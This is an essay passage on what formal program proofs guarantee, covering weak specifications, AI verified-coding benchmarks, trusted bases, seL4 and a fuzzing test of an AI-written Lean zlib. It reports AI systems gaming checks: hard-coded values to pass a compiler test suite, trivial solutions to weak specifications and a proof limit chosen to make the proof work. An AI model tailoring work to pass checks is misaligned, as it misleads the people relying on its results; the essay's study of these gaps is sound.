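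The Clay Mathematics Institute also offers a million-dollar prize for this problem, but it hasn't yet accepted the proof. Its president, Martin Bridson, called the announcement one of "historic significance", but the institute's website still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). The prize rules require publication in a suitable outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians worldwide. They match De Millo, Lipton and Perlis's account of how a theorem comes to be believed, and they predate proofs that a computer can confirm in an afternoon. The wait will probably add little evidence that the hypothesis is true, but two years may be about the right amount of time to find out whether anyone can explain the proof.

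## What a specification makes a verified program do

Mathematicians had discussed the Riemann Hypothesis for 167 years before Claude proved it, and Mathlib already contained a formal statement of it. New programs rarely have a statement that is so well understood. Someone must first write a specification, the formal statement of what the program must do, and the AI system that writes the code may write the specification too. Premise 4, that the formal statement expresses what people mean, is therefore harder to establish for programs than for famous theorems.

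### Preconditions and postconditions

In 1969 the British computer scientist Tony Hoare introduced the form that many specifications still follow, now called a Hoare triple. It is written {P} C {Q}, where P is a precondition, C is a program and Q is a postcondition. The triple means that if P is true when C starts, Q is true when C finishes. It guarantees nothing if P is false at the start.

A toy program from a June 2026 presentation by Lean's developers shows how one proves such a triple:

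```
input b
a := b
a := a + a
a := a - b
```

The postcondition is that `a` equals v, the number the program read. One can prove it by working backwards. For `a` to equal v after the last line, a − b must equal v before it. The third line replaces `a` with a + a, so before that line 2a − b must equal v. The second line replaces `a` with `b`, so before that line 2b − b, which is b, must equal v. The first line makes this true. Each step is a substitution, so software can carry it out and a kernel can check it.

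These substitutions rely on a formal model of the programming language, a set of rules that define what each command does to the computer's memory. The proof relates the program's behaviour in this model to the specification, and it fixes the program's meaning only in that sense. It contains nothing about the program's purpose, so it would still hold if `a` were a price or a dose of medicine. Nobody could tell from the theorem that Andres Erbsen of Google devised the program, whose last two lines can be repeated any number of times, to test how well proof tools cope with long programs.

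Hoare's original triples express partial correctness, which means that if the program finishes, the postcondition holds. Total correctness also requires that the program finishes. Suppose a loop subtracts 1 from a whole number x until x is 0. The loop is partially correct for the postcondition "x is 0" whatever the starting value, because it can only end when x is 0. But if x starts at −1, the loop never ends, so total correctness needs the precondition that x is at least 0. A program that always runs forever is partially correct for every specification, including one whose postcondition can never hold.

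Total correctness can be much harder to prove than partial correctness. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) examined CLEVER, a benchmark of 161 small programming tasks in Lean, and found two tasks that depend on open conjectures. One of them involves Collatz sequences. A loop that follows a Collatz sequence until it reaches 1 is easy to write, but a proof that the loop always ends would prove the Collatz conjecture.

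A specification can also be another program. Refinement means proving that everything a detailed program does is something a simpler model allows. Suppose the model of a queue is a single list, where new items join at the end and old ones leave at the front. Adding to the end of a long list is slow, so the real program keeps two lists, one for the front of the queue and one for the back in reverse order. The lists [1, 2] and [4, 3] represent the queue [1, 2, 3, 4]. To add 5, the program puts it at the head of the second list, which gives [5, 4, 3], and the pair now represents [1, 2, 3, 4, 5], as in the model. When the front list runs out, the program reverses the back list and uses it as the new front. If every operation preserves this correspondence and returns the same answer as the model, so does every sequence of operations, and a reader only has to understand the one-list version. The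 proof of the operating-system kernel seL4 uses refinement on a much larger scale.

### Sorting a list

Suppose someone wants a program that sorts a list of numbers, and specifies that the output must be in increasing order. As Amster and colleagues point out, a program that ignores its input and returns an empty list meets this specification, because nothing in an empty list is out of order. The proof takes one line in Lean:

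```
def OutputSorted (f : List Int → List Int) : Prop :=
  ∀ xs, (f xs).Pairwise (· ≤ ·)

example : OutputSorted (fun _ => []) := fun _ => List.Pairwise.nil
```

Requiring the output to have the same length as the input doesn't help much, since the program could return a row of zeros. The usual remedy is to require a rearrangement of the input, with every number appearing as often as before:

```
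def Sorts (f : List Int → List Int) : Prop :=
  ∀ xs, (f xs).Pairwise (· ≤ ·) ∧ (f xs).Perm xs
```

For whole numbers, these two conditions leave exactly one possible output for each input. In that respect the specification is complete, but it still leaves a good deal open:

- **Running time.** A program can try every ordering of the list until it comes to a sorted one. Twenty different numbers have about 2.4 × 10^18 orderings, so at a billion orderings per second this could take 77 years.
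- **The order of equal items.** Two equal numbers are interchangeable, but two people with the same exam score are not. If a list of people is in alphabetical order and someone sorts it by score, they may expect ties to stay alphabetical, and "sorted" and "rearrangement" don't guarantee this.
- **Leakage of secrets.** Insertion sort, a common simple method, makes 999 comparisons on 1,000 different numbers that are already in order and 499,500 if they are in reverse order. Anyone who can time the program learns something about a list they can't see.

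The rearrangement condition also matters for less obvious tasks. One problem in a widely used set of programming exercises is to sort only the items at every third position and leave the others alone. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a specification with three conditions: the output is a rearrangement of the input, the other positions are unchanged, and the items at every third position are in order. Without the first condition, a program could fill every third position with zeros and still meet the specification.

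A precondition can ruin a specification too. Here the author wanted a function that looks up the item at position k, but the precondition requires k to be both smaller and larger than the length of the list:

```
theorem lookup_spec (f : List Int → Nat → Int) (xs : List Int) (k : Nat)
    (h : k < xs.length ∧ xs.length < k) : f xs k = 42 := by omega
```

If a specification's precondition can never be true, the theorem that `f` meets the specification is vacuously true, whatever `f` does. If another verified function calls `f`, its author has to prove the precondition and will find that they can't. But when the input comes from a user or a network, nobody proves the precondition, so the program runs even though its valid proof guarantees nothing about what it does.

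### Why secrecy needs two runs

A Hoare triple describes one run of a program at a time. If the run starts in a state that satisfies P, it ends in one that satisfies Q. Whether a program leaks a secret depends on how different runs compare, so the timing leak in the sorting example isn't just the result of somebody forgetting to add a condition.

A specification of single runs is a list of allowed runs, and a program meets it if each of its runs is on the list. No such specification can permit every program that keeps a secret and exclude every program that doesn't. If the secret is 0 or 1, a program that always prints 0 reveals nothing about it, and neither does one that always prints 1. To permit both programs, the list must allow printing 0 and printing 1, whatever the secret is. But then every run of a program that prints the secret is also on the list, so that program meets the specification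 too.

The leaking program also refines a model that allows any output of 0 or 1, so refinement by itself doesn't preserve secrecy.

To specify that a program doesn't reveal its secrets, we can compare two runs with the same public input and different secrets, and require that an observer sees the same thing both times. A theorem in Lean can cover every such pair. But the observer has to be able to see everything an attacker might measure. If the model of the language has no clock, the two runs may look identical even though one takes twice as long.

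Leonardo de Moura gives an example involving timing in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*. An AI system rewrites a library for encrypted connections, and the new code passes every test but contains a branch that depends on bits of the secret key. He writes that a proof of constant-time behaviour would catch this instantly. That is true only if someone has thought to require constant time. He adds that such proofs need specialised languages for reasoning about timing and memory.

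### The part that people have to read

Fermat's Last Theorem takes two lines to state in Lean, however long its proof is. A longer program, by contrast, usually does more things, and each needs a description in the specification. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) converted 43 real-world code repositories into Lean projects to test AI systems. The projects contain 743 functions to implement and 2,705 specifications, or about 63 per project. *VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 189 small tasks, with a median of nine lines of code and four lines of specification. Its longest specification, at 62 lines, is longer than any of its programs.

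How much specification people have to read depends on how much a program does, not on how long its code is. A sorting program could have a thousand lines of optimisations, and its specification would still be one sentence. People can also skip the specifications of internal functions, just as they can skip the lemmas in a proof. But they have to read about every feature that a user can see and every kind of input that can go wrong. Most large programs have many of both, and developers keep adding more.

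When a theorem needs many new definitions, as in the classification of finite simple groups, people have to read those definitions to know what was proved. This is the normal case for software. The statement of Fermat's Last Theorem has not changed since 1637, but software changes after someone has proved it correct, and each change in what it should do means another specification to read.

### How well AI systems write verified code

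Several benchmarks measure whether AI systems can write programs with proofs. Their scores are hard to compare because some benchmarks supply the specification and others have the AI write it.

AI systems have become very good at proving that a small program meets a specification supplied by people. In May 2025, OpenAI's o3 was the best model Ye and colleagues tested on the VERINA benchmark. It wrote correct code for 72.6% of the tasks and good specifications for 52.3%, but only 4.9% of the proofs on a single attempt. Seven months later, Harmonic's Aristotle settled 183 of the 189 proof tasks, or 96.8% (Shanker, 2025, *Aristotle achieves SOTA 96.8% proof generation on VERINA*). Logical Intelligence reports 100% for its own system on the page *Aleph Prover*. Both of these later figures come from the developers and cover only the proofs, not writing the code or the specification.

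*A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, September 2025) tested nine models on writing both code and proof for thousands of supplied specifications. In Dafny, 82% of the tasks were solved by at least one model, compared with 44% in Verus (a tool for verifying Rust programs) and 27% in Lean. Dafny and Verus find many proof steps automatically, while Lean needs them written out or produced by tactics. Bursuc and colleagues think the models also did worse in Lean because they were trained on mathematical rather than software proofs. These models are now more than a year old, so the figures are a lower limit on what AI systems can do.

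Larger programs remain harder. On the Vero benchmark, an AI system has to implement every function in a project and prove every specification. The best system Ye and colleagues tested, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at its highest effort setting, completed 27 of the 43 projects, with a limit of 90 minutes each. It proved 87.3% of the specifications, but the rest often depended on facts about the whole project that it never worked out. Claude Opus 4.8 completed eight projects and was often still writing proofs when time ran out. Newer models would probably do better.

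Vero also has real examples of what a specification leaves open. In five cases, an AI system replaced an algorithm that was hard to verify with a simpler, less efficient one. Each replacement behaved correctly and met all the specifications, which did not rule out slow programs. Ye and colleagues don't count this as cheating, but the owner of a large database might object to the slower program.

### Proved against the wrong specification

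Harmonic's *Aristotle Learns to Code* reports that Aristotle proved 160 of the statements in the VERINA benchmark and showed that 23 others were false. In those 23 tasks, the benchmark's own code did not meet its specification. At least two people had reviewed every task, and every program and specification had passed its tests. About one task in eight still had a mistake in the code or the specification that was found only by attempting a proof.

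Sosso and colleagues found many more errors in CLEVER. They had three AI systems, based on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5, attempt the whole benchmark, and the results suggested that 80 of the 161 reference specifications were wrong. CLEVER's creators reviewed and accepted every finding.

More than half of the errors were slips in writing Lean. The most common was to write "and" where the author meant "if … then". Suppose a function should return the largest item of a list if the list isn't empty. The faulty version requires, for every list, that the list isn't empty and that the function returns its largest item. No function can meet this specification, because the empty list is a possible input. Another 21 cases were mostly misreadings of the task's description.

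As in mathematics, an error that weakens the statement often doesn't prevent a proof. Claude proved programs correct against 34 of the flawed specifications, and GPT-5.4 did so for 33. De Moura argues that wrong assumptions show up during a proof as obligations that nobody can meet. The 23 false statements in VERINA support his argument, but in CLEVER, attempts to prove programs correct exposed only about half of the flawed specifications.

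CLEVER's scoring had a related gap. It counted an AI system's specification as correct if the system could prove that exactly the same programs satisfy both that specification and the reference one. This is trivially true when no program satisfies either specification, whatever they were meant to express. Sosso and colleagues found two such proofs among Claude's successes. They suggest also requiring an example program that meets each specification.

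These errors make it hard to give one figure for how well AI systems do on CLEVER. The original evaluation in 2025 found one complete success in 161 tasks. By the same standard, which requires a match with the reference specification, Claude succeeded on 59 in the new study. That figure is too low, because it counts some tasks as failures only because Claude did not reproduce the benchmark's mistakes. When Claude used its own specifications, and Sosso and colleagues left out four tasks that were impossible for other reasons, it succeeded on 151 of 157, or 96.2%. But the AI systems themselves judged whether those specifications were valid. Sosso and colleagues inspected Claude's verdicts, but the result still depends on the same kind of AI review that missed real errors in mathematical statements.

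Bursuc and colleagues inspected a small random sample of successful solutions by hand. About 9% of the specifications were too weak, and another 15% were poor translations from another language. When a specification was weak, the models sometimes gave trivial solutions, which were correct for the task as written.

A commenter on the programming forum Lobsters, discussing de Moura's essay, describes a similar pattern in specifications that people write with AI in TLA+, a language for describing systems. One line defines "valid" as "P or Q", and the theorem is that something with neither P nor Q isn't valid, which only repeats the definition. This is one person's impression, but the mistake is easy to make if the goal is a long list of proved theorems.

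### Testing a specification

People can test a specification much as they test a program, by trying it on examples. It should accept right outputs and reject wrong ones. One VERINA task is to remove the item at position k from a list, counting from 0. The precondition is that k is less than the length. The postcondition has three parts: the result is one item shorter, the items before position k are unchanged, and the later ones have moved down by one. For the list [1, 2, 3, 4, 5] and k = 2, the right answer is [1, 2, 4, 5]. Each of three wrong answers breaks a different part:

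| Wrong answer | Condition that excludes it |
|---|---|
| [1, 2, 4] | The result is one item shorter |
| [2, 2, 4, 5] | Earlier items are unchanged |
| [1, 2, 4, 4] | Later items move down by one |

If someone had left out one of the conditions, the specification would have accepted the wrong answer that the condition rules out. Somebody has to think of the right examples to test a specification, just as with a mathematical definition.

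Running the tests is hard because a specification is a logical statement, which a computer can't always evaluate. Yang, Li and colleagues had AI models prove in Rocq that a specification accepts each correct example. The best model's specifications passed all the tests on 28% of 164 problems, and the worst model's on 1.2%. But even the best prover could confirm all the correct examples for only 30.5% of the specifications written by human experts. The low scores therefore reflect weak provers at least as much as weak specifications. *AuXSpec* (2026) describes the same obstacle in Lean, where having to prove each test case makes it expensive to train AI systems to write specifications.

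Vero lets an AI system submit a formal proof that no program can meet a specification, or that several specifications contradict each other. These proofs exposed several errors that human reviewers had missed. They can't expose a specification that is too weak, because some program does meet it.

*SWE-Proof* (2026) measured how much a good specification helps an AI system solve real software problems reported by users. Without a formal specification, the system solved 85.0% of them. Asking it to write its own specification and prove its solution correct did not help, but giving it a correct specification raised the share solved to between 94.0% and 96.2%, depending on the verification tool. *SWE-Proof* concludes that the specification is the bottleneck. That seems right, although part of the gain may have nothing to do with proof, because a correct specification also states exactly what the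 users wanted, which a bug report often doesn't.

### De Moura's case for verifying AI-written software

De Moura's essay argues for proof because AI systems already write a lot of code and people check little of it. According to de Moura, Google and Microsoft report that AI generates 25% to 30% of their new code. Careful review was never fully reliable either, and for two years it missed Heartbleed, a bug in a widely used encryption library.

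Tests have a further weakness if the author can tailor the code to them. De Moura says that a C compiler Anthropic built with AI agents contains hard-coded values whose only purpose is to satisfy the test suite. He argues that an author can't game a proof this way, because a proof covers every possible input.

This is true of inputs, but an author can still game a weak specification, as with the sorting program that returns an empty list. De Moura welcomes the shift of difficulty to the specification. He expects engineers to spend their time deciding what software should do, which he regards as the real engineering work. When a specification is hard to write, he recommends refinement, in which a person and an AI system write a simple, slow program that is obviously correct, and the AI then writes a fast one and proves the two equivalent.

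His main example is zlib, a compression library used almost everywhere. With little human guidance, Claude converted it to Lean and proved that decompressing a compressed file gives back the original. The first version of the theorem applied only to data smaller than one gigabyte, a limit the AI chose because it made the proof work. In the version Lean's developers presented in June, the library's user sets the limit.

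A program that doesn't compress anything would also satisfy the main theorem. If "compress" and "decompress" both return their input unchanged, the original data always comes back. The theorem on its own doesn't require the compressed file to be smaller, or to be readable by anyone else's copy of zlib. Claude's version also passed the original library's tests, which is evidence that it handles the real format. The tests remain useful after the proof because they cover something the theorem leaves out.

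Cade Metz of *The New York Times* reports that the startups &Truth, Axiom and Logical Intelligence, as well as Anthropic and OpenAI, hope to use Lean to verify the world's software. He adds that somebody first has to specify how each application should behave, and that designers can't anticipate everything that will go wrong once people use it.

### Whether verified components compose

Many bugs arise where two components meet, and testing each component separately doesn't show that they work together. De Moura's most disputed claim is that if each component is proved to meet a shared specification, the combination is "guaranteed correct by construction".

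Hoare's rules state precisely how verified programs combine. If {P} A {Q} and {Q} B {R} are true, then {P} A; B {R} is true, where "A; B" means running A and then B. A's postcondition has to supply B's precondition, but nobody has to re-examine the code of A or B. This is an advantage over testing, and it works for any number of components in a row.

A Lobsters commenter objected that verified code fails in practice most commonly in a few places, one of which is where verified components are combined. Each component can satisfy its own specification while their interaction breaks a requirement on the whole system. Another commenter wondered whether "shared specification" meant a global specification that all the components refer to.

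The two positions are compatible because they concern different properties. Hoare's rule guarantees R and whatever follows from R, but nothing about a property that no component's specification mentions. The rule also assumes that B starts after A has finished. If two components run at the same time and change the same data, each needs a further guarantee that the other won't interfere.

Compressing a message and then encrypting it can leak secrets, even if the compression program is proved to always allow the original to be recovered and the encryption program is proved to make any two messages of equal length indistinguishable to an eavesdropper. In 2012 Juliano Rizzo and Thai Duong demonstrated an attack called CRIME on web connections that compressed data before encrypting it, using the same compression method as zlib. A browser sends a secret cookie with each request, and an attacker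 can trick it into including a guess at part of the cookie in the same request. Compression shortens repeated text, so a correct guess makes the message slightly shorter. Encryption doesn't hide this difference in length, so the attacker can tell which guesses are correct and recover the cookie piece by piece.

Neither program violates its specification. The broken requirement is that an eavesdropper sees the same thing whatever the cookie is. It applies to the whole system, and checking it means comparing pairs of runs. Someone who had written this requirement down and tried to prove it would have got stuck, because compressed messages have different lengths, and could have found the attack before Rizzo and Duong did. De Moura's guarantee would then have worked as he describes, but only after a person had thought of the requirement.

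## What a program proof takes for granted

A proof can establish that a formal model of a program meets its specification, but the program runs on a physical machine. Premise 5 is that the model matches the machine. The two can differ even when the program is a few lines long and the specification is correct.

### A correct midpoint that overflows

Binary search finds an item in a sorted list by looking at the middle position and discarding the half that can't contain the item. The program keeps two positions, `low` and `high`, and ensures that the item, if it is in the list, lies between them. The middle is (low + high)/2, rounded down. In a list of 1,000 items, the program looks at most ten times.

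A proof of the program has to show that the midpoint lies between `low` and `high`, since otherwise the program might look outside the list. Lean can prove this in one step:

```
example (low high : Int) (h : low ≤ high) :
    low ≤ (low + high) / 2 ∧ (low + high) / 2 ≤ high := by omega
```

`Int` is Lean's type of whole numbers of any size. Many real programs use 32-bit integers instead, and the largest of these is 2,147,483,647. On most machines, a sum above this limit wraps around to a negative number. Suppose `low` is 1,200,000,000 and `high` is 1,600,000,000. The midpoint should be 1,400,000,000. But the sum, 2,800,000,000, is too large, so the machine subtracts 2^32 and gets −1,494,967,296. Half of that is −747,483,648, and the list has no such position. Lean's own 32-bit type behaves the same way:

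```
#eval ((1200000000 : Int32) + 1600000000) / 2   -- -747483648
```

The proof about `Int` is correct, but it describes a machine whose integers have no size limit. If the statement had used `Int32` instead, it would have been false and the attempt to prove it would have failed.

Joshua Bloch, who wrote the binary search in Java's standard library, disclosed in 2006 that it had contained this bug for about nine years. The version in Jon Bentley's textbook *Programming Pearls* had the same bug, although Bentley had proved it correct. The sum can overflow only in a list of more than a billion items, and hardly anyone tests with lists that long. The usual fix is to compute `low + (high − low)/2`. Positions in a list are never negative, so no intermediate result is larger than `high`.

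Choosing a model with 32-bit numbers isn't always enough either. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) counts 191 kinds of undefined behaviour in the 1999 C standard. If a program does any of these things, the standard allows the compiled code to behave in any way. Signed integer overflow is one of them. Several compilers treated x + 1 > x as always true, yet computed the largest integer plus 1 as the smallest integer. A proof that assumes signed integers wrap around would therefore be wrong about C.

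### The layers below the proof

The model of the language is one of several layers between a theorem and a running program. Each has to do its part for the guarantee to hold:

| Layer | What it must do |
|---|---|
| Model of the language | Give each command the meaning it has when the program runs, including limits on numbers and memory |
| Unverified code around the proved part | Supply inputs in the form the proof assumes, and pass on the outputs unchanged |
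| Compiler | Produce machine code that behaves as the model prescribes |
| Runtime, the support code that a language adds to every program | Allocate memory and carry out basic operations correctly |
| Operating system | Read files, send messages and keep other programs out of this program's memory |
| Hardware | Execute instructions as the manual describes and keep stored data intact |
| Physical surroundings | Stay within the temperature, voltage and radiation the hardware can tolerate, with nobody tampering |

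All of this belongs to the program's trusted base, along with the proof checker and the specification. Further proofs can remove a layer from the trusted base, as CakeML's developers did when they verified its compiler, but these proofs rely on a model of the layer below.

### Testing compilers with random programs

Yang and colleagues spent three years looking for errors in C compilers with Csmith, a program that writes random C programs. Their method resembles running several proof checkers on the same proof:

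1. Csmith writes a program that has only one correct result under the C standard. When the program runs, it prints a checksum, a number calculated from the final values of its variables.
2. Several compilers translate the program, and the computer runs each translation.
3. If the checksums differ, at least one compiler has made a mistake. With three or more compilers, the majority usually shows which.

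"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" describes tests using Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. The tests led to more than 325 bug reports to the developers of 11 compilers. Every compiler tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. One version of GCC compiled a comparison incorrectly, so the resulting program treated 1 as greater than 255. Even with optimization switched off, the usual precaution, Csmith found 4 bugs in GCC and 19 in LLVM.

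One of the 11 compilers was CompCert, which Xavier Leroy and his colleagues had verified in Rocq. Yang and colleagues found errors only in its front end, which interprets the source text, and in its model of the PowerPC processor. CompCert's proof didn't cover the front end, where six bugs led to wrong results. One of them made CompCert treat −1 ≤ 1 as false because it compared the numbers as if they had no sign. Another two bugs came from the processor model. One PowerPC instruction has room for a 16-bit number, which can't go below −32,768, but the model had no such limit, and CompCert produced an instruction containing −44,432. The next tool in the chain rejected the instruction, so no faulty program resulted.

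None of these bugs contradicts CompCert's theorem. The theorem didn't cover the front end, and the processor model had the same sort of fault as the proof about binary search. Csmith found no errors in the verified middle of CompCert, though it found errors in that part of all the other compilers. By early 2011, after about six years of processor time, the development version of CompCert was the only compiler in which Csmith could find no wrong translations. CompCert's main developer had by then extended the proof to some of the front end, partly because of the bug reports. John Regehr, one of Csmith's creators, later pointed out that confidence in CompCert still depends on whether its formal descriptions of C and the processor are right.

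Comparing compilers also worked better than Knight and Leveson's experiment with 27 student programs might suggest. Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers give the same wrong answer. Their explanation is that most compiler bugs occur while the compiler transforms its internal version of a program, which differs a lot from one compiler to another. Compiling source code with two unrelated compilers and comparing the results is therefore an easy and fairly strong test for someone who has a proof about that code.

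### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

A distributed system keeps copies of its data on several computers so that it can keep running when one fails. The computers follow a protocol to agree on the data, which is hard to program correctly. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined three research systems with machine-checked proofs: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. They read the code, fed it damaged files and disordered network traffic, and spent more than eight months searching specifically for errors in the protocols.

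Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs, none of them in a protocol. Eleven affected what they call the shim layer, the mostly handwritten code that connects the proved part to the network and the disk. Three were in verification tools and two in specifications.

Chapar's proof assumed that the network delivers messages reliably, but the shim layer sent them by UDP, which may lose a message or deliver it twice. A second copy of an old update could then overwrite a newer one. Verdi saved a snapshot of its data after every 1,000 events, but it erased the old snapshot before the new one was safely on the disk, so a crash in between destroyed data. In both cases the proved code behaved as its theorem stated, given the input it received.

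One of the eleven shim-layer bugs showed up while proved code was running. A function in Verdi lists the requests a server has missed, calling itself once for each request. Each call uses part of the stack, a limited area of memory. When a server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, the stack overflowed and another server crashed. Verdi's developers had generated this function from verified Rocq code, and the theorem about it was true, but functions in Rocq's logic never run out of memory.

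The worst tool bug violated premise 3 because it let programs pass without a proof check. When the prover crashed, IronFleet's build tool misread the resulting messages and reported success, even for programs that assert `False`. IronFleet's own distribution caused this crash because it paired a 64-bit prover with 32-bit libraries. One of the two specification bugs let Fonseca and colleagues change seven lines of IronFleet so that it no longer recognized duplicate requests, and the proof still passed.

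For comparison, Fonseca and colleagues looked at a year of bug reports for four widely used systems without proofs. Of the 555 bugs, 12 were in the protocols, with at least one in each system. They warn against comparing the totals, since the verified systems were prototypes with few features and users. But finding no protocol bugs in the verified systems in eight months is good evidence that the proofs worked.

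Fonseca and colleagues also explain why the verified parts did so much better. A verified component can break its specification only if the programmer makes a mistake and a matching mistake in the specification or the verifier hides it. In unverified code, one mistake is enough to cause a bug. The bugs occurred in code that was typically only a few hundred lines long, so people can concentrate their testing there. The researchers built a set of tests for this purpose that detects 13 of the 16 bugs. It misses the stack overflow, which comes from memory that the program uses without explicitly asking for it.

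### seL4 and its list of assumptions

seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls the hardware and keeps other programs apart. In 2009 a team in Sydney completed a proof in Isabelle that its C code meets its specification. Its sizes at the time, mostly from Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics*, were:

| Part | Lines |
|---|---|
| C code | 8,700, of which 7,500 verified |
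| Assembly code | 600, unverified |
| Most abstract specification | about 4,900 |
| Proof | 200,000 |

The abstract specification describes what the kernel does but not how. For example, it lets the scheduler choose any program that is ready to run, while a more detailed specification sets a rule based on priorities. The proof shows that the C code refines the detailed specification, which in turn refines the abstract one. The work exposed 144 bugs in the C code, after testing and student projects had found 16. According to Heiser's *seL4* (2026), the kernel had 10,000 to 12,000 lines by March 2026 and the proofs had well over a million.

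seL4's developers publish a list of what the proof assumes. In seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume*, the main items are:

- **Assembly code.** About 340 lines for Arm processors are correct.
- **Hardware.** It behaves as the formal model predicts, and nobody has tampered with it.
- **Caches and address tables.** The kernel manages the processor's fast copies of data and memory addresses correctly.
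- **Boot code.** About 1,200 lines bring the kernel into a correct initial state.
- **Virtual memory.** The developers have identified every condition under which the kernel's own use of memory is safe. Isabelle doesn't force them to be complete here.
- **Devices with direct memory access.** Such devices, often network cards and disks, can write to memory without going through the processor. They are absent or don't overwrite the kernel.
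- **Side channels.** The model includes every way in which information can leak. Only the proof of confidentiality needs this.

The seL4 Foundation acknowledges that the last assumption is false. The confidentiality proof is still valid, but it covers only the channels in the model, which don't include timing. Someone who stores encryption keys on such a system therefore needs other protection against timing attacks. The Foundation has since announced a confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm processors, under the same assumptions.

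For some processors, the list of assumptions doesn't include a correct C compiler, even though seL4's developers use GCC, in which Csmith found many bugs. After GCC has translated the kernel, automatic tools try to prove that the resulting machine code does the same as the C code. This check has to run again for every new build, whereas CompCert's developers proved their compiler correct for every program it translates, but it lets people keep the compiler they already have. A bug in GCC matters only if it affects seL4, and then the tools should fail to find a proof.

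The Foundation separately names two further assumptions, that Isabelle checked this proof correctly (premise 1) and that Isabelle's logic is consistent (premise 2). It advises anyone worried about the proof to worry about the physical and low-level assumptions instead, because they are much more likely to cause problems.

seL4's record supports this advice. According to seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs*, nobody has found a functional correctness defect in the verified code since 2009, despite constant testing and more than a decade of use. Over the same period, small defects turned up in every class of unverified code in the kernel, including the boot code and the assumptions about compilers and hardware. Heiser cites a rule of thumb of one to three bugs per 1,000 lines, which would mean roughly 10 to 30 in 10,000 lines of ordinary code. This record comes from the kernel's own developers, but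 the code and the proofs are public, and anyone who found a defect in verified code would have an excellent reason to publish it.

People can also lose the guarantee by using seL4 in a way the proof doesn't cover. The proof applies only to particular single-core configurations, and the multicore version has had defects. Even users with the right configuration may expect too much of the proof. *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* (Sison, 2026) reports that what developers would expect from the manual is "not quite yet what's been proved". The paper also describes an attempt to prove that seL4 prevents timing leaks. That proof will rely on a new contract between hardware and software, so someone will have to check whether real processors satisfy it.

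A program proof assumes that the hardware works correctly, but an attacker may be able to make it misbehave. In a Rowhammer attack, a program reads the same memory locations so often that bits in neighbouring locations flip. The program can then change data it has no permission to write, without breaking any rule that the kernel enforces. Heiser writes that the proof's guarantees no longer hold if someone can make the hardware misbehave like this.

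### Attacking a verified compression library

In the spring of 2026, Kiran Gopinathan, who later traced the false Collatz disproof to a kernel bug, tested the Lean version of zlib that Claude had written and proved correct. He described the test on his blog, kirancodes, in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*. He gave the code to a Claude agent with standard bug-finding tools, after removing all theorems and documentation so that they wouldn't discourage the agent from looking for bugs. The agent ran 16 fuzzers, programs that feed random and damaged input to the code, for about 19 hours. It found two flaws in 105,823,818 runs.

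One bug was in the code that opens ZIP archives. An archive's header gives the size of the compressed data, and the library used this number without checking it against the actual file size. The header of a 156-byte file could give a size of several exabytes (billions of gigabytes), and the program crashed when it tried to allocate that much memory. No theorem covered this part of the library. Gopinathan at first described everything he tested, including the archive handling, as verified code, which shows how easily a user could make the same mistake.

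The other flaw was in Lean's runtime. To store n bytes, the runtime requested 24 + n bytes of memory, with the extra 24 for bookkeeping. It calculated this sum in 64-bit arithmetic, which wraps around at 2^64, so if n was 2^64 − 1, the largest possible number, the result was 23. The runtime reserved 23 bytes, and the program then tried to read a practically unlimited amount of data into them. In principle, an attacker can use such an overflow to overwrite other data. The binary search bug was also an overflow, but this one was in the runtime, which proofs about the library don't cover. The flaw was in every version of Lean 4 up to then and affected every program that reads a file in this way. Proof checkers that use the runtime also depend on its correctness, as the developers found with another overflow in August.

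The proof was right, since one fault was outside its scope and the other was in its trusted base. Gopinathan finds it more remarkable that the agent found no memory errors in the library's own Lean code. That is impressive, but the library's main theorem probably explains only part of it. The theorem guarantees that decompression works on data the library itself has compressed, whereas an attacker can send any file. The protection against such files comes mostly from the Lean language, which doesn't normally let a program read or write outside an array, so a Lean program with no theorems would have much of the same protection.

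### Fetzer's objection

In the previous section's examples, a better specification could have closed the gap. The philosopher James Fetzer argued that no improvement could ever close the gap between a proof and a machine. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis had doubted proofs of programs because nobody reads them, but Fetzer's objection would apply even if everyone did. According to the abstract of Fetzer (1988), *Program verification*, the idea of verifying a program rests on an ambiguity. The argument goes roughly like this:

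1. An algorithm is a logical structure, and people can prove theorems about logical structures.
2. A program that runs on a computer is a causal model of an algorithm. What it does depends on physical causes.
3. A proof can't establish how physical causes will behave. People have to learn that from observation, and observations can't give certainty.
4. Therefore no proof can guarantee what a running program will do.

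Fetzer concluded that a completely reliable method for guaranteeing a program's performance "is not even a theoretical possibility". Many computer scientists were furious. *Editorial Process Verification*, a letter to the journal, accused him of misrepresenting their goals by assuming that verification was meant to guarantee correctness absolutely.

Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, gives a short refutation of the claim that program verification is impossible, taken literally. Verifying a program means comparing it with a specification. If the specification is logically equivalent to "true", every program meets it and the proof takes one step, so one can verify even a program that runs on a real machine. But the refutation works only because this specification doesn't require the machine to do anything. If a specification requires a certain number to appear on a screen, the proof needs some assumption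 about the screen, and Fetzer's third step applies.

A better reply is to accept Fetzer's argument that a proof can't establish that a machine will behave correctly. A proof can still establish that the machine will behave correctly if certain assumptions are true. The seL4 Foundation takes this position. It agrees that proof gives no absolute guarantee about the physical world, but it values the list of assumptions because people can examine a few small items instead of many thousands of lines of code. If the system fails in a way that the theorem excludes, at least one assumption must be false, so the developers can look for the cause there.

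Such a conditional theorem also helps to estimate risk. Suppose a proof depends on ten assumptions, and engineers have good evidence that each has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of being false. The chance that at least one is false is then at most 1 in 100, whether or not they are independent. The proof shows that the failures it rules out can happen only if an assumption is false, so the chance of such a failure is also at most 1 in 100. The engineers' evidence for the assumptions comes from observation, as Fetzer said it must.

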